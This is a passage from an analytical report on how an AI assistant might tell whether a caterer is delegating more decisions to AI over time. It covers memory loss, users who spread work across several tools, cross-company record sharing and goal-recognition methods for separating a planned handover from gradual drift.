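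An assistant that knew the survival rate could correct for it by dividing each month's count by *s*^*k*. But the correction is so sensitive to *s* that moderate uncertainty about it can hide even whether delegation is rising or falling. Given the 6.6 records from five months ago, Dana made about 11 requests that month and has since nearly doubled her delegation if *s* was 0.9, but she made about 39 and has since cut it by half if *s* was 0.7.

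Real stores don't lose records this evenly. A system that merges similar records might turn forty invoice requests into one note that Dana sends invoices on Fridays, but keep each pricing decision separate because no two are alike. Her delegation would then seem to have moved from clerical work to important decisions, even if the mix had never changed. Merging can also have the opposite effect and lose a rare record. In one of the *DynamicMem* histories, a user's preference for technical white papers came from a single email. A system that consolidates its memories answered correctly at the first three checkpoints, but by the fifth, a growing number of records about workshops and cooking had crowded the email out. If Dana once mentioned that she planned to hand over all her pricing by the summer, that remark could be lost the same way.

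### What a monthly tally would fix

An easy way to avoid the false trend is to count requests as they arrive. Ordinary software could add one to a counter whenever Dana made a request and write a line at the end of each month, such as "Month 3: 18 requests; 8 invoices, 9 suppliers, 1 price". The count wouldn't depend on the model's memory. In the sixth month, the line for the first month would still show 10 requests, even if every record of those requests were gone.

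The tally takes twelve lines a year, so the 200 lines that Claude Code loads at the start of a session could hold more than sixteen years of it. It needs protection from the rest of the memory system, because a model told to merge stale entries might well start with lines that are old and nearly identical. The safest arrangement is a file that the software can add to and the model can only read.

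Some products already generate similar summaries for other purposes. Anthropic's help page for its older memory system mentions a monthly recap that Claude builds from chat history, and OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes an annual one. Both companies tie the recap to the user's memory settings, and pausing memory hides Claude's. A summary written afterwards can also cover only what still exists. If the assistant compiled Dana's tally in the sixth month from its surviving notes, it would reproduce the false trend.

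Even a tally written on time leaves out the size of each request, who made the choices, and whether Dana checked the results. More columns could cover some of this, but someone has to think of them in advance. The categories can also shift. If a new version of the model began to file "which supplier is cheapest?" under prices instead of suppliers, the tally would show a move towards pricing that never took place. To fix that, the same version would have to sort all the requests again, using the originals or at least the forty-word entries described earlier. At roughly 30 kilobytes, the entries for Dana's 120 requests would already be too long for Claude Code to load automatically, but the assistant could keep them in a separate file and open it when needed.

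Deletion is a harder problem. When Dana deletes a chat, the software can subtract the request from the tally or leave it in. If it subtracts the request, and she tends to clear out old chats, the tally will again undercount her past requests. If it leaves the request in, it keeps a trace of something she chose to erase. A monthly total reveals very little, so keeping it seems defensible if Dana knows about it, but a tally with many detailed categories would be more intrusive.

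The assistant also has to look at the tally. In the *DynamicMem* tests, systems scored between 52% and 57% when a question named one of the person's habits and asked for the details. With the same memory, they scored between 5% and 10% when they received only a situation, such as a time on Sunday morning with coffee just poured, and had to recognise which routine fit it. An assistant might have six correct totals in its context window and still set the price of the wedding menu without considering them. The product could be set up to have it compare the totals every month, although someone would then have to decide how large a change is worth mentioning.

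Finally, the tally covers only the requests the software counts. If Dana moves her invoicing to another company's tool, the total will fall even though she delegates as much as before.

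## What one assistant cannot see when a principal uses many tools

Suppose Dana's assistant has a perfect tally. It knows that it received 10 requests in the first month and 30 in the sixth. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can count each request as one decision. The assistant still can't tell whether Dana is delegating more of her decisions, because the number it receives is a product of three others:

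requests seen = *v* × *p* × *n*

Here *n* is the total number of decisions the business has to make that month, *p* is the delegation share, and *v* is the visible fraction, the share of Dana's delegated decisions that reaches this assistant. If Dana delegates 40% of 100 decisions and sends half of those to this assistant, it sees 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 decisions, but it can't work out *n*, *p* or *v* from that number alone.

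### Dana's alternative histories

At least three simple histories would produce the rise from 10 to 30, and a fourth would hide a much larger rise.

| What happened | Decisions (*n*) | Delegation share (*p*) | Visible fraction (*v*) | Requests seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana delegated more | 100, then 100 | 10%, then 30% | 100%, then 100% | 10, then 30 |
| Dana dropped her other tools | 100, then 100 | 30%, then 30% | 33%, then 100% | 10, then 30 |
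| The business grew | 100, then 300 | 10%, then 10% | 100%, then 100% | 10, then 30 |
| Dana took up other tools | 100, then 100 | 10%, then 60% | 100%, then 17% | 10, then 10 |

If Dana cancelled two subscriptions and moved everything to this assistant, a warning about her growing reliance on AI would be wrong, because she would be delegating the same amount as before. If she took up other tools instead, the assistant would see no change in how much she used it and would have no reason to say anything, even though she would be delegating six times as many decisions.

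The explanation could also be a mixture. If the business grew by half and the visible fraction doubled, requests would triple (1.5 × 2 = 3) with no change in the delegation share. Both changes are ordinary over six months. Whenever requests triple, the share has risen only if *v* × *n* grew less than threefold, and the assistant observes neither *v* nor *n*.

### What the count can establish

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow its possible values to a range but not to a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this problem from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. Missing data is one of his main examples. A larger sample brings more observations but also more gaps, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

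Suppose the assistant somehow learns that Dana makes 100 decisions every month. In the first month it saw 10 of them, all delegated. She may have made the other 90 herself or given them all to other tools. If *q* is the unknown fraction of those 90 that she gave to other tools, then

*p* = 0.10 + 0.90 × *q*

Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, her delegation share was between 10% and 100%. The range is as wide as the share of decisions the assistant didn't see. In the sixth month the assistant saw 30 decisions, so the share was between 30% and 100%. The change could be anything from a fall of 70 percentage points (from 100% to 30%) to a rise of 90 (from 10% to 100%). Although the assistant's own count tripled, it still doesn't know whether Dana's share went up or down. Five more years of perfect records wouldn't narrow the ranges for these two months.

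Assumptions can narrow the ranges. Researchers with missing data often assume that it is "missing at random", meaning roughly that the cases they can't see resemble the ones they can. Manski argues that this is rarely credible when the data come from passive observation. It would be absurd for Dana, because the assistant sees only the decisions she delegated and would conclude that she delegates everything.

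A milder assumption is that the visible fraction, *v*, stayed the same. If it did, and *n* stayed at 100, her share must have tripled. The assistant would then know the direction of the change but not the level, because the share could have gone from 20% to 60% (if *v* was one half) or from 30% to 90% (if *v* was one third). But this conclusion depends on a guess about tools the assistant has never seen. The trade-off is an example of Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", which holds that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

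The assistant might also settle on the simplest explanation, that more requests mean more delegation. Manski knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Here, a good season or a cancelled subscription could also plausibly explain the increase in requests.

The calculation is useful even though its ranges are wide, because it shows which missing fact would be most valuable. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach to gaps in surveys in 1954, but in 1977 he came to see such wide ranges as useless. In Dana's case, her share must have risen if its highest possible value in the first month was below 30%, the lowest possible value in the sixth. That would be true if she gave fewer than 20 decisions to other tools in the first month, which would mean this assistant received more than a third of what she delegated then. As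 long as *n* is steady, the assistant could learn the direction from that one fact, without a full account of her other tools.

### How many tools people use

Many assistants can't assume they see even a third of what a principal delegates to AI. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. The percentages who had used each of eight assistants in the past month add up to 292%, or about 2.9 assistants per person. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey of 170 users, found an average of 2.83, with only 17.6% using a single assistant. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports lower figures because it covers all adults, including those who use no chatbot, but its shares for seven chatbots still add up to 116%, so some people must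 use more than one.

The number of tools is not the visible fraction, since a person can open three assistants and give almost everything to one. Zou therefore asked people which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, and about 43% named at least two. Zou also identified each person's primary assistant, defined as the one that handles the majority of their tasks. Dividing the share of people who call an assistant primary by the share who used it in the past month gives a rough idea of how often it sees most of a user's delegation:

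| Assistant | Used in past month | Primary assistant | Primary, as a share of its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |

The assumption that an assistant handles most of its user's AI tasks would usually be right for ChatGPT and usually wrong for the other three. The survey relies on consumers' descriptions of their own habits and covers only general assistants. If Dana's booking software has its own AI, the assistant would see an even smaller fraction of Dana's AI tasks.

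People who rely on several assistants also tend to leave slightly less complete records with each of them. In Zou's data, each additional assistant a person relied on was associated with 0.12 more privacy measures, such as using temporary chats or deleting histories, after adjustment for age, attitudes and other factors.

### Why the visible part is a poor sample

People choose different tools for different tasks, so each of Dana's assistants sees a skewed sample of what she delegates. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people's coding but the primary assistant of only 7% of people overall, so what it sees of a typical user's requests is likely to lean heavily towards code.

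*One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study of how people make these choices. Ten participants in their twenties, mostly graduate students, designers and developers, recorded each use of an AI model for four days, producing 129 entries. All ten had a primary model and turned to others as needed. Four had the same favourite for work and private life, three used their primary model only for work, and three had a different favourite for each. One of them sent casual questions about pharmacies and car maintenance to a fast, cheap model and kept the strongest model for work, where errors took longest to fix. This person would appear to delegate only trivia in the cheap model's conversations, and nearly everything important in the strong model's.

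The same study gives reasons to doubt that one assistant sees a constant fraction of a principal's delegation. Participants changed their models' roles after a recommendation from a friend, a post by an expert or a change in cost, and one said he switched as soon as a new model scored higher on a programming benchmark. If Dana did the same, this assistant's count would jump or collapse within a week, even if she delegated the same amount overall. A jump is most likely just after the assistant improves, when a real increase in delegation is also most plausible.

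Participants also copied work between models. One brainstormed an essay with ChatGPT and polished it with Claude. Another pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini to look for supporting evidence, then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. Combining the two companies' logs would make this second participant's task look like three separate tasks.

When a principal uses one assistant to check another's work, both can misjudge how closely she supervises them. Suppose Dana asks this assistant to recommend a supplier, then pastes the recommendation into a rival and asks what is wrong with it. She has delegated one decision and checked it. But to this assistant she appears to have accepted the recommendation without question, while the rival sees a new request about suppliers, which looks like more delegation.

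### What the provider can link

The company behind an assistant sees far more than the assistant, but it can't necessarily assemble one principal's history either. Many businesses use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to it. Because Anthropic has "no reliable way" to group these requests into sessions, it had to analyse 998,481 actions from API traffic one at a time in its study of agents' autonomy. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an action in software Anthropic doesn't see.

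Suppose Dana asks Claude directly about fish suppliers, and her bookkeeping software also sends requests to Claude through the API. Anthropic receives both, but if it can't reliably tell which of the bookkeeping requests belong to the same piece of work, it is even less likely to know that they concern the person who asked about fish suppliers. The visible fraction can therefore be well below 100% even for a principal who uses only one company's models. Anthropic has called for industry-wide research on linking API requests without sacrificing privacy, but such linking would still cover only the traffic each provider receives.

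### What a wider view would have to supply

The assistant lacks *v* and *n*, and most ways of widening its view supply only *v*. If all of Dana's AI tools combined their counts and removed duplicates, the total would equal *p* × *n*. That total would reveal the hidden rise from 10 to 60, and it would show no change if she had only dropped her other tools. But it would not distinguish greater delegation from a growing business, because it rises from 10 to 30 in both cases.

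To tell those apart, someone has to measure the work that Dana doesn't delegate. A caterer's order book might be a good enough guide. If bookings tripled along with the requests, growth is the more likely explanation, and checking this doesn't require reading any conversations. Dana could supply both numbers if asked, though asking has its own difficulties, discussed later.

### Logs the principal keeps

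A principal can keep its own records, which is the least intrusive way to learn what fraction of its delegation one assistant sees. Anthropic lets people monitor Claude Code with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. According to a blog post by the vendor Hyrax, *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), organisations have also been able to retrieve full transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their developers' machines since August 2026. A firm that collected such records from every tool could count its delegation over time and show the totals to any assistant it chose.

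The firm would face three tedious problems, none of which requires new science. It would need one definition of a task, or the same supplier decision would count once in one tool and five times in another. It would also need a label that follows a task from tool to tool, so that a second opinion from another tool counts as checking. Logs from company accounts would still miss whatever employees do on personal ones.

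The privacy objection depends on who reads the logs. Dana wouldn't be invading her own privacy by counting her requests, though her transcripts may contain her customers' addresses and allergies. In a larger firm, the employer would be reading its staff's conversations. In a choice experiment, Zou estimated that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep them out of AI training. For highly sensitive tasks, the first figure rose to $15.24. The choices were hypothetical, so the ratio is probably more informative than the dollar amounts. It suggests that a firm should log the date, tool and kind of task, but not the text. That would be enough to show a trend in the amount of delegation, but not to judge who made the decisions.

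### Memory carried between assistants

Moving memory between assistants seems like a natural way to fill the gap, and some products already allow it, mainly for convenience. Participants in the diary study lost their context when they switched models and had to explain their goals again. Four of them sometimes stayed with a familiar model because starting again elsewhere seemed too much trouble. Pyo and colleagues propose a portable "task card" that would hold the goals, constraints and earlier outputs of a piece of work so that another model could continue it.

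A card like that would help the next model finish the wedding menu, but it wouldn't show how many other menus Dana had delegated. An imported memory rarely includes counts either, and it is only a snapshot. If Dana imports her history from another tool in the third month and keeps using that tool, the assistant won't see what she delegates to it afterward and could wrongly conclude that she had stopped using it. A small file of monthly totals, updated each month, would track her delegation much better than a detailed description of her preferences.

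People may also have good reasons to keep their assistants apart. One participant never took personal problems to her work model. Alongside the portable card, Pyo and colleagues suggest separating a user's work from other parts of life within a model's memory, because users now have to choose between keeping their whole history and erasing it. Someone who discusses a divorce with one assistant and invoices with another may be keeping them apart on purpose. Importing everything would improve the estimate of *v*, but it would also give the second company what the person had chosen to tell only the first.

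### Models built from the screen

Software that records the whole screen could, in principle, capture Dana's use of every tool on her computer as well as the work she does there by hand. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. It takes screenshots when the user types or clicks, and a model turns them into a written description of what the user is doing. A second model uses these descriptions to propose statements about the user, such as that they are struggling with part of a paper, and gives each statement a confidence score. The system then retrieves similar stored statements and revises them using the new evidence. An audit component tries to block information that the user wouldn't expect the system to record.

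The researchers first tested the system on email. Eighteen people each supplied their last 200 messages and judged a sample of the resulting statements. On average, they rated 76% of the sampled statements accurate, and they rated all of those with the highest confidence score accurate. In a second test, the system observed five people's screens for five days, and these participants rated 79% of the sampled statements accurate.

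No one has used this system to count delegated decisions, and five days is far too short to test whether it could follow a trend. Its searches favour recent statements, and it rewrites old ones as evidence comes in, so it would also need a separate monthly count, as a chat assistant does.

A wider view also doesn't guarantee a better understanding. For one of the simulated people in the *DynamicMem* benchmark, a single professional certification appeared first in an email, then in a LinkedIn announcement and then in a WhatsApp message. A tool with access to one application would have had only a fragment of the record. But Xie and colleagues gave the memory systems the logs from every application, and the profiles still got worse over time. A record of the screen is also incomplete. One of Shaikh's participants kept noticing that their phone activity went unrecorded, and a caterer makes many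 decisions on the phone or in the kitchen.

This method intrudes on privacy more than any other here. In the email test, participants flagged 7 of the 180 statements they reviewed, or about 4%, as violations of their privacy. One participant flagged two and was surprised to see friends named, who had not given their consent. Another flagged three and complained of a confident but false statement that the system had drawn from a phishing email. In the screen test, the audit let through inferences on sensitive topics because the person had already discussed them with others.

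Shaikh and colleagues recommend that these models run on the user's own computer or on infrastructure the user controls, and that users be able to edit or delete what the system infers. This addresses much of the objection to sending such data to an AI company, but someone could still break in, or an employer could insist on seeing the results. The five people in the screen test were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and one said that without that trust, "I would never install this thing." Two occasionally forgot that it was running. To measure delegation, the software would still have to process everything it captures, but it could keep only a daily count of tasks done by hand and tasks given to AI, and delete the rest.

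### Records shared between companies

AI companies could also pool what they know about a principal. British gambling firms similarly each saw only the bets that a customer placed with them. In 2020 their regulator, the Gambling Commission, challenged the industry to build a "single customer view" that would identify people at risk across competing firms. The result is a scheme called GamProtect.

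Operators in the scheme share a single event. A customer tells one operator, for example, that they have a gambling addiction or are seeking treatment. The operator confirms this, closes the account and sends the scheme the person's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. The other operators, who receive no betting history, check for a match among their own customers, close any account they find and notify the person.

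Miller (2024), an executive director of the Gambling Commission, said in the speech *GamProtect Launch Event* that the scheme had so far identified 5,527 people, of whom 88% had a match with at least one other operator and 66% with at least two. By 20 March 2026, 12,778 people had been registered, according to the Commission's *GamProtect*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request. The matches show that rival companies can link records of the same person at a useful scale. They also show how partial each operator's view was, although an open account doesn't prove that the person was using it. These figures don't show whether the scheme reduces harm, and the Commission holds no data on how many attempts to gamble the scheme has blocked.

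GamProtect is a weaker precedent for tracking a trend. The industry also considered scoring all customers against markers of harm and sharing the details of those at high risk, which would have been much closer to forecasting someone's behaviour. According to the *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, the operators never fully developed that option. They chose to share what customers had declared about themselves, but tracking a trend in delegation requires a baseline from the months before anyone suspects a problem. Companies would therefore have to pool records on every principal, including the great majority with nothing to worry about.

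That would be hard to justify on the same grounds. The ICO thought the sharing was likely to be proportionate because it could protect people from serious harm. It still advised the operators to treat a few contact details as health data, since anyone on the list probably had a gambling problem, and to prepare for people who object to the processing. Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* (2026) reports that a person's details remain available for matching for five to 35 years, then stay in an archive for another seven. Delegating a lot of work to AI is not an illness and often does no harm, but a list of the businesses that do it could help fraudsters find owners who have stopped checking their invoices.

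Another concern, noted by the gambling lawyer Nick Arron, is that operators might use the shared data for business purposes. Miller answered that the flag carries no further details and that the scheme has protections against unfair advantage. Monthly counts of a customer's requests to each AI company would be much more tempting to use this way, because they would show every company how much business it was losing to the others. Payment Expert points out that the same gambling firms have no shared system for payment fraud, although the law permits one, and suggests that commercial interests are the most likely reason. A regulator pressed for GamProtect, and work on its legal basis took several years.

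Cryptography could reduce what the companies learn. The ICO suggested that the operators consider secure multiparty computation, a family of methods that let several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs. A simple version can add up Dana's requests. Suppose this assistant received 10, a second tool 20 and a third 5. The assistant's provider picks a secret random number, say 417, adds 10 and passes 427 to the second company. The second adds 20 and passes on 447, and the third adds 5 and returns 452. The provider subtracts 417 to get the total, 35, so the visible fraction is 10/35, or about 29%. As long as the companies follow the rules and don't collude, the provider doesn't learn how the other 25 requests were divided, and the other two companies don't learn anyone else's count. With only two tools, the provider can find the other company's count by subtracting its own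 from the total.

The companies would first have to establish that the three accounts belong to the same Dana, which means exchanging the kind of personal details that GamProtect uses. Dana could get the same total by asking each tool for its monthly count and adding them up herself. GamProtect relies on operators sharing information because a person with a gambling problem may not tell the next operator about it. A principal who wants to know where her delegation is heading can pass on the numbers herself. Sharing between companies would add most for principals who would rather not pass on their numbers, but their objection to it is also the strongest.

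## Telling a planned handover from drift

Suppose Dana adds up the counts from all her tools, compares them with her order book and finds that her delegation share has risen from 10% to 30%. The assistant would then know that she is delegating more, but not whether she planned to. She may have decided in January to hand over the office work by the summer so that she could spend her time cooking. Or she may have drifted, handing over one job after another because each was a nuisance that day. A planned handover should end roughly where the plan does, but where drift ends depends on what keeps it going, which the next section covers.

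### How goal recognition works

Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since at least the 1980s. Goal recognition means inferring what an agent (a person, a robot or a program) is trying to achieve from part of its behaviour. The usual method begins with a list of possible goals, each with a prior, which is its probability before any behaviour comes in. The recogniser then estimates the likelihood of the observed acts under each goal, meaning how probable those acts would be if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

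P(*G* | *O*) = P(*O* | *G*) × P(*G*) / (the sum of the same product over every goal on the list)

Here *G* stands for a goal and *O* for the agent's observed acts. The result is the posterior probability of the goal given those acts.

The likelihoods are the hard part, because there are usually many ways to pursue a goal. Older methods compared the acts with a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced the library with planning software, which searches for the cheapest series of actions that reaches a goal. They run it twice for each goal, once to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed acts and once to find the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost gives the likelihood:

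Δ = cost with the observed acts − cost without them

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The constant β sets how strongly the agent is assumed to avoid unnecessary cost. The likelihood is high if the acts are a shortcut to the goal, which makes Δ negative, and low if they are a detour.

In one of their examples, a walker crosses a grid with six possible destinations, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2. After six steps, reaching destination A costs about 11.2 via the observed path and 8.1 otherwise, so Δ is about 3.2. For C, Δ is only 0.8. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is between seven and eight times as probable as A if the two started equal. The walker was actually taking a roundabout route to E, which became the clear favourite only after eleven steps.

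The same calculation shows which of Dana's acts are informative. Suppose she spends an afternoon writing down how she sets her prices. If she wants to hand over all pricing by the summer, this might reduce the total effort from 12 hours to 10, so Δ is −2 and the likelihood is 0.88. If she only wants this month's menus priced, it might raise the effort from 2 hours to 5, so Δ is 3 and the likelihood is 0.05. This favours the larger goal by nearly nineteen to one. But if asking for an invoice would save her ten minutes under either goal, even a hundred such requests would not change the odds.

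### Why drift breaks the method

Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent is pursuing one of the listed goals and is more likely to take a cheap route than an expensive one. Their method does tolerate detours. Their own earlier version accepted only perfectly efficient behaviour and would have ruled out all six of the walker's destinations. But tolerance of this kind has limits. Masters and Sardina, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that leading cost-based systems gave counter-intuitive results when the agent was only slightly irrational. Recognisers also depend on assumptions about whether the agent knows that someone is watching and whether it is cooperating, as Masters and Vered point out in *What's the Context?*

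Drift violates the more basic assumption that a series of requests has an overall purpose. Each request in a drifting run has its own purpose, such as getting an invoice out by Friday, and Dana may pursue it very efficiently.

In a first-person account of ordinary phone use, one writer describes using an assistant to decide where to eat, choose between two vendors' quotes and rephrase an email. Later that week, the writer could not cleanly separate the decisions they had made from those they had only approved. They describe two hundred small handovers, each reasonable, that added up to a transfer they had never chosen. This is one person's report, and two hundred is probably not an exact count. The writer was also only about 40% confident that such a process leads to a meaningful loss of control rather than ordinary convenience.

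Still, a goal recogniser could go badly wrong on a run like this. Suppose its list contains only "hand over all my decisions" and "keep deciding, but get help with chores", and each handover is just 5% more probable under the first. If the recogniser treats the two hundred handovers as independent evidence, the odds in favour of the first goal grow by a factor of 1.05^200, or about 17,000. It would assign near-certainty to a plan that never existed, and more data would push the probability higher. The handovers aren't independent, since one good result encourages the next request, but the larger error is that the list omits the true explanation.

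Under Bayes' rule, the posteriors always add up to 1, so a goal can get a high posterior even if it explains the record poorly. If two goals start out equally probable and have likelihoods of 0.002 and 0.001, the better one gets a posterior of 67%. The list of candidate explanations therefore needs to include one that involves no overall goal.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a system. An "agent" acts to reach a goal, while a "device" follows a rule that links its immediate circumstances to its next action. Each description starts with a probability of one half. In the paper's tests, a triangle moved through a small maze with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. When it followed the walls, the device description received nearly all the probability, because a rule for turning at a wall predicted its moves far better than any of the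 goals did, even though one could also say that it wanted to avoid walls. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description received nearly all the probability. The same happened when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

Two of the other tests are closer to Dana's situation. In one, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The description of it as an agent fitted better than the description of it as a device only when the researchers allowed for a change of goal. A principal who changes her plan halfway through could therefore look as if she never had one. In the other test, the triangle moved at random. The device description got 92% of the probability, although both descriptions predicted the moves poorly.

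Drift might follow the rule "If a job is tedious and the last one like it went well, hand it over." This rule predicts that Dana will delegate more after good results and that each new kind of task will resemble the one before. However, nobody has tried comparing this explanation with a planned handover in a case like hers. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and his co-authors tested their method only in small grid worlds.

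A handover may also be partly planned and partly drift. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, measured by how well a goal predicts behaviour. Dana could have planned to hand over her invoicing and then drifted into handing over her pricing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds that it is hard to distinguish one goal from a more detailed version of it. Dana's first two months of requests would look much the same whether she meant to hand over the invoices or the whole office.

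### Three explanations of Dana's record

The assistant can compare three explanations of Dana's six months: a planned handover, drift, and a busy season that will pass. The table below applies the same invented likelihoods to two sets of priors. In these likelihoods, the steady rise and the move from invoices to suppliers to prices are twice as likely under a planned handover as under drift, and three times as likely as under a busy season.

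| Explanation | Likelihood of the record | Prior A | Posterior A | Prior B | Posterior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned handover | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Drift | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Busy season | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

For the first set, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.08, which add up to 0.29. Dividing each by 0.29 gives the posteriors (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). Drift leads at 52%. For the second set, the products are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, and the plan leads at 50%. Dana did the same things in both cases, so the leading answer changed only because the assistant started from a different opinion about how common plans are.

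Both sets of priors are reasonable. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) shows how to estimate priors by watching the same agent pursue goals repeatedly, but the assistant has seen only one run of delegation from Dana. Other principals' runs could supply a base rate if someone recorded which ones were planned. The usage studies described earlier don't record this. Without such records, the assistant would do better to report that the probability of a plan is between 21% and 50% than to pick one figure.

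The list of explanations the assistant considers matters as much as the priors. If it left out drift and kept the ratio between the other two explanations from the first set of priors, the probability of a plan would rise from 21% to 43%. If it considered only plans, that probability would be 100%.

### Observations that would separate them

An observation helps distinguish a planned handover from drift to the extent that its probability differs between the two. One way to find such observations is to look for landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a goal must take, whatever route they choose. This method scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks observed so far. If Dana wants the assistant to run her pricing, she has to give it her costs at some point and let it send out prices without her approval.

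Landmarks were designed to tell goals apart, but drift can pass through the same landmarks as a planned handover. Dana might share her costs because one quote needed them, then turn off approvals on a busy afternoon, without planning a handover. The best evidence of a plan is an act that takes her effort now and benefits her only if the handover goes ahead. The expectations in this table are reasonable guesses, not findings.

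| Observation | Planned handover | Drift | Busy season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, such as written pricing rules | Comes before the tasks that need it | Rare, or comes after a problem | Rare |
| Order of new tasks | Follows what the next stage requires | Follows the last success or the latest nuisance | Follows whatever the season has multiplied |
| After a bad mistake | Dana corrects the instructions and continues | She may take that kind of task back | She does whatever is quickest |
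| When bookings fall | Delegation continues on schedule | It stays up out of habit | It falls back |

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to draft a letter ending her part-time bookkeeper's contract. Let the probability of that request be 0.20 under a plan, 0.04 under drift and 0.02 in a busy season, when she would need the bookkeeper most. The request raises the probability of a plan from 21% to 61% with the first set of priors, and from 50% to 86% with the second. A plan is now the most likely explanation under both sets of priors, which still gave different leading explanations after 120 ordinary requests.

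Cost-based methods miss acts that reveal a goal without advancing it. *Goal recognition via model-based and model-free techniques* (2020) gives the example of people who open a savings account before they buy a house. In the simulated task, opening the account brought the purchase no closer, so planning-based methods couldn't connect the two, but methods that learn from past cases could pick up the correlation. Dana's equivalent might be a question about renting a cottage for all of August. A system would need many earlier runs with known outcomes to learn what such questions usually mean.

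*Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments in which people often recognised a goal quickly and correctly from motions that were far from optimal, and took longer over optimal ones. An assistant might similarly learn more about Dana's intentions from a needlessly elaborate handover of one small task than from months of sensible requests.

But the assistant may never see these acts, or may not remember them. Dana could write to the bookkeeper herself. If she asks the assistant to write the letter, it is a one-off event, and Ma and colleagues found in their tests that this kind of information was the hardest to recover from memory.

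### What someone wants and how they err

The table of observations relies on assumptions about how people with plans behave and how people without them slip. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that such assumptions cannot come from behaviour alone. They describe a person with two components. The reward function *R* gives a score to every act in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner *p* turns those wants into acts, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

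π = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Dana's requests are therefore compatible with wanting to hand over everything, wanting to hand over nothing, or having no preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so a longer record or a view of all her tools would not solve this problem.

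They argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails too, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants only to perform exactly the acts they perform. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person's wants are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what the person wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the mirror image produces the same behaviour and is about as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a Dana who wants to give up control and succeeds from one who wants to keep it and always does the reverse.

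Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which wants are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People routinely make such assumptions, for instance when they take someone's regret as a sign that the person acted against their own wishes.

Critics reply that the same reasoning would count against simplicity in physics. One could explain the whole history of the universe by an empty starting point and a "law" that lists every event, but physicists don't conclude that simplicity is useless. The critics add that showing a sensible account of a person is complicated doesn't show that it is more complicated than the simplest way of producing the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer that second claim only as a conjecture. Defenders answer that physicists can check their theories by predicting events, whereas dividing behaviour into wants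 and mistakes is a further step that prediction doesn't require. The critics do weaken the claim that simplicity favours the absurd explanations, but they leave the argument about mirror images largely intact because it doesn't depend on that claim.

Common sense easily rules out the mirror image. Dana's assistant will find it harder to choose between two sensible explanations. She may want to stop handling pricing and be handing it over efficiently, or she may want to keep it but give in whenever she is tired. No general assumption about human nature rules out either one, so the assistant would need to know something about Dana herself. Her account of her plans is an obvious source, but using it assumes that people can report their intentions accurately, which this report discusses later.

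*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of a person's behaviour lead to only small errors in inferring what that person wants. This would help an assistant that slightly misjudged how often Dana gives in to tiredness, but not one that mistook a lapse for a plan, because that error is not small.

A known bias can even be useful. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever reward they prefer, so the move doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which does reveal it. If the assistant knew that Dana was impatient, it could learn something from the jobs she handed over before it could do them well.

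### How well language models recognise goals

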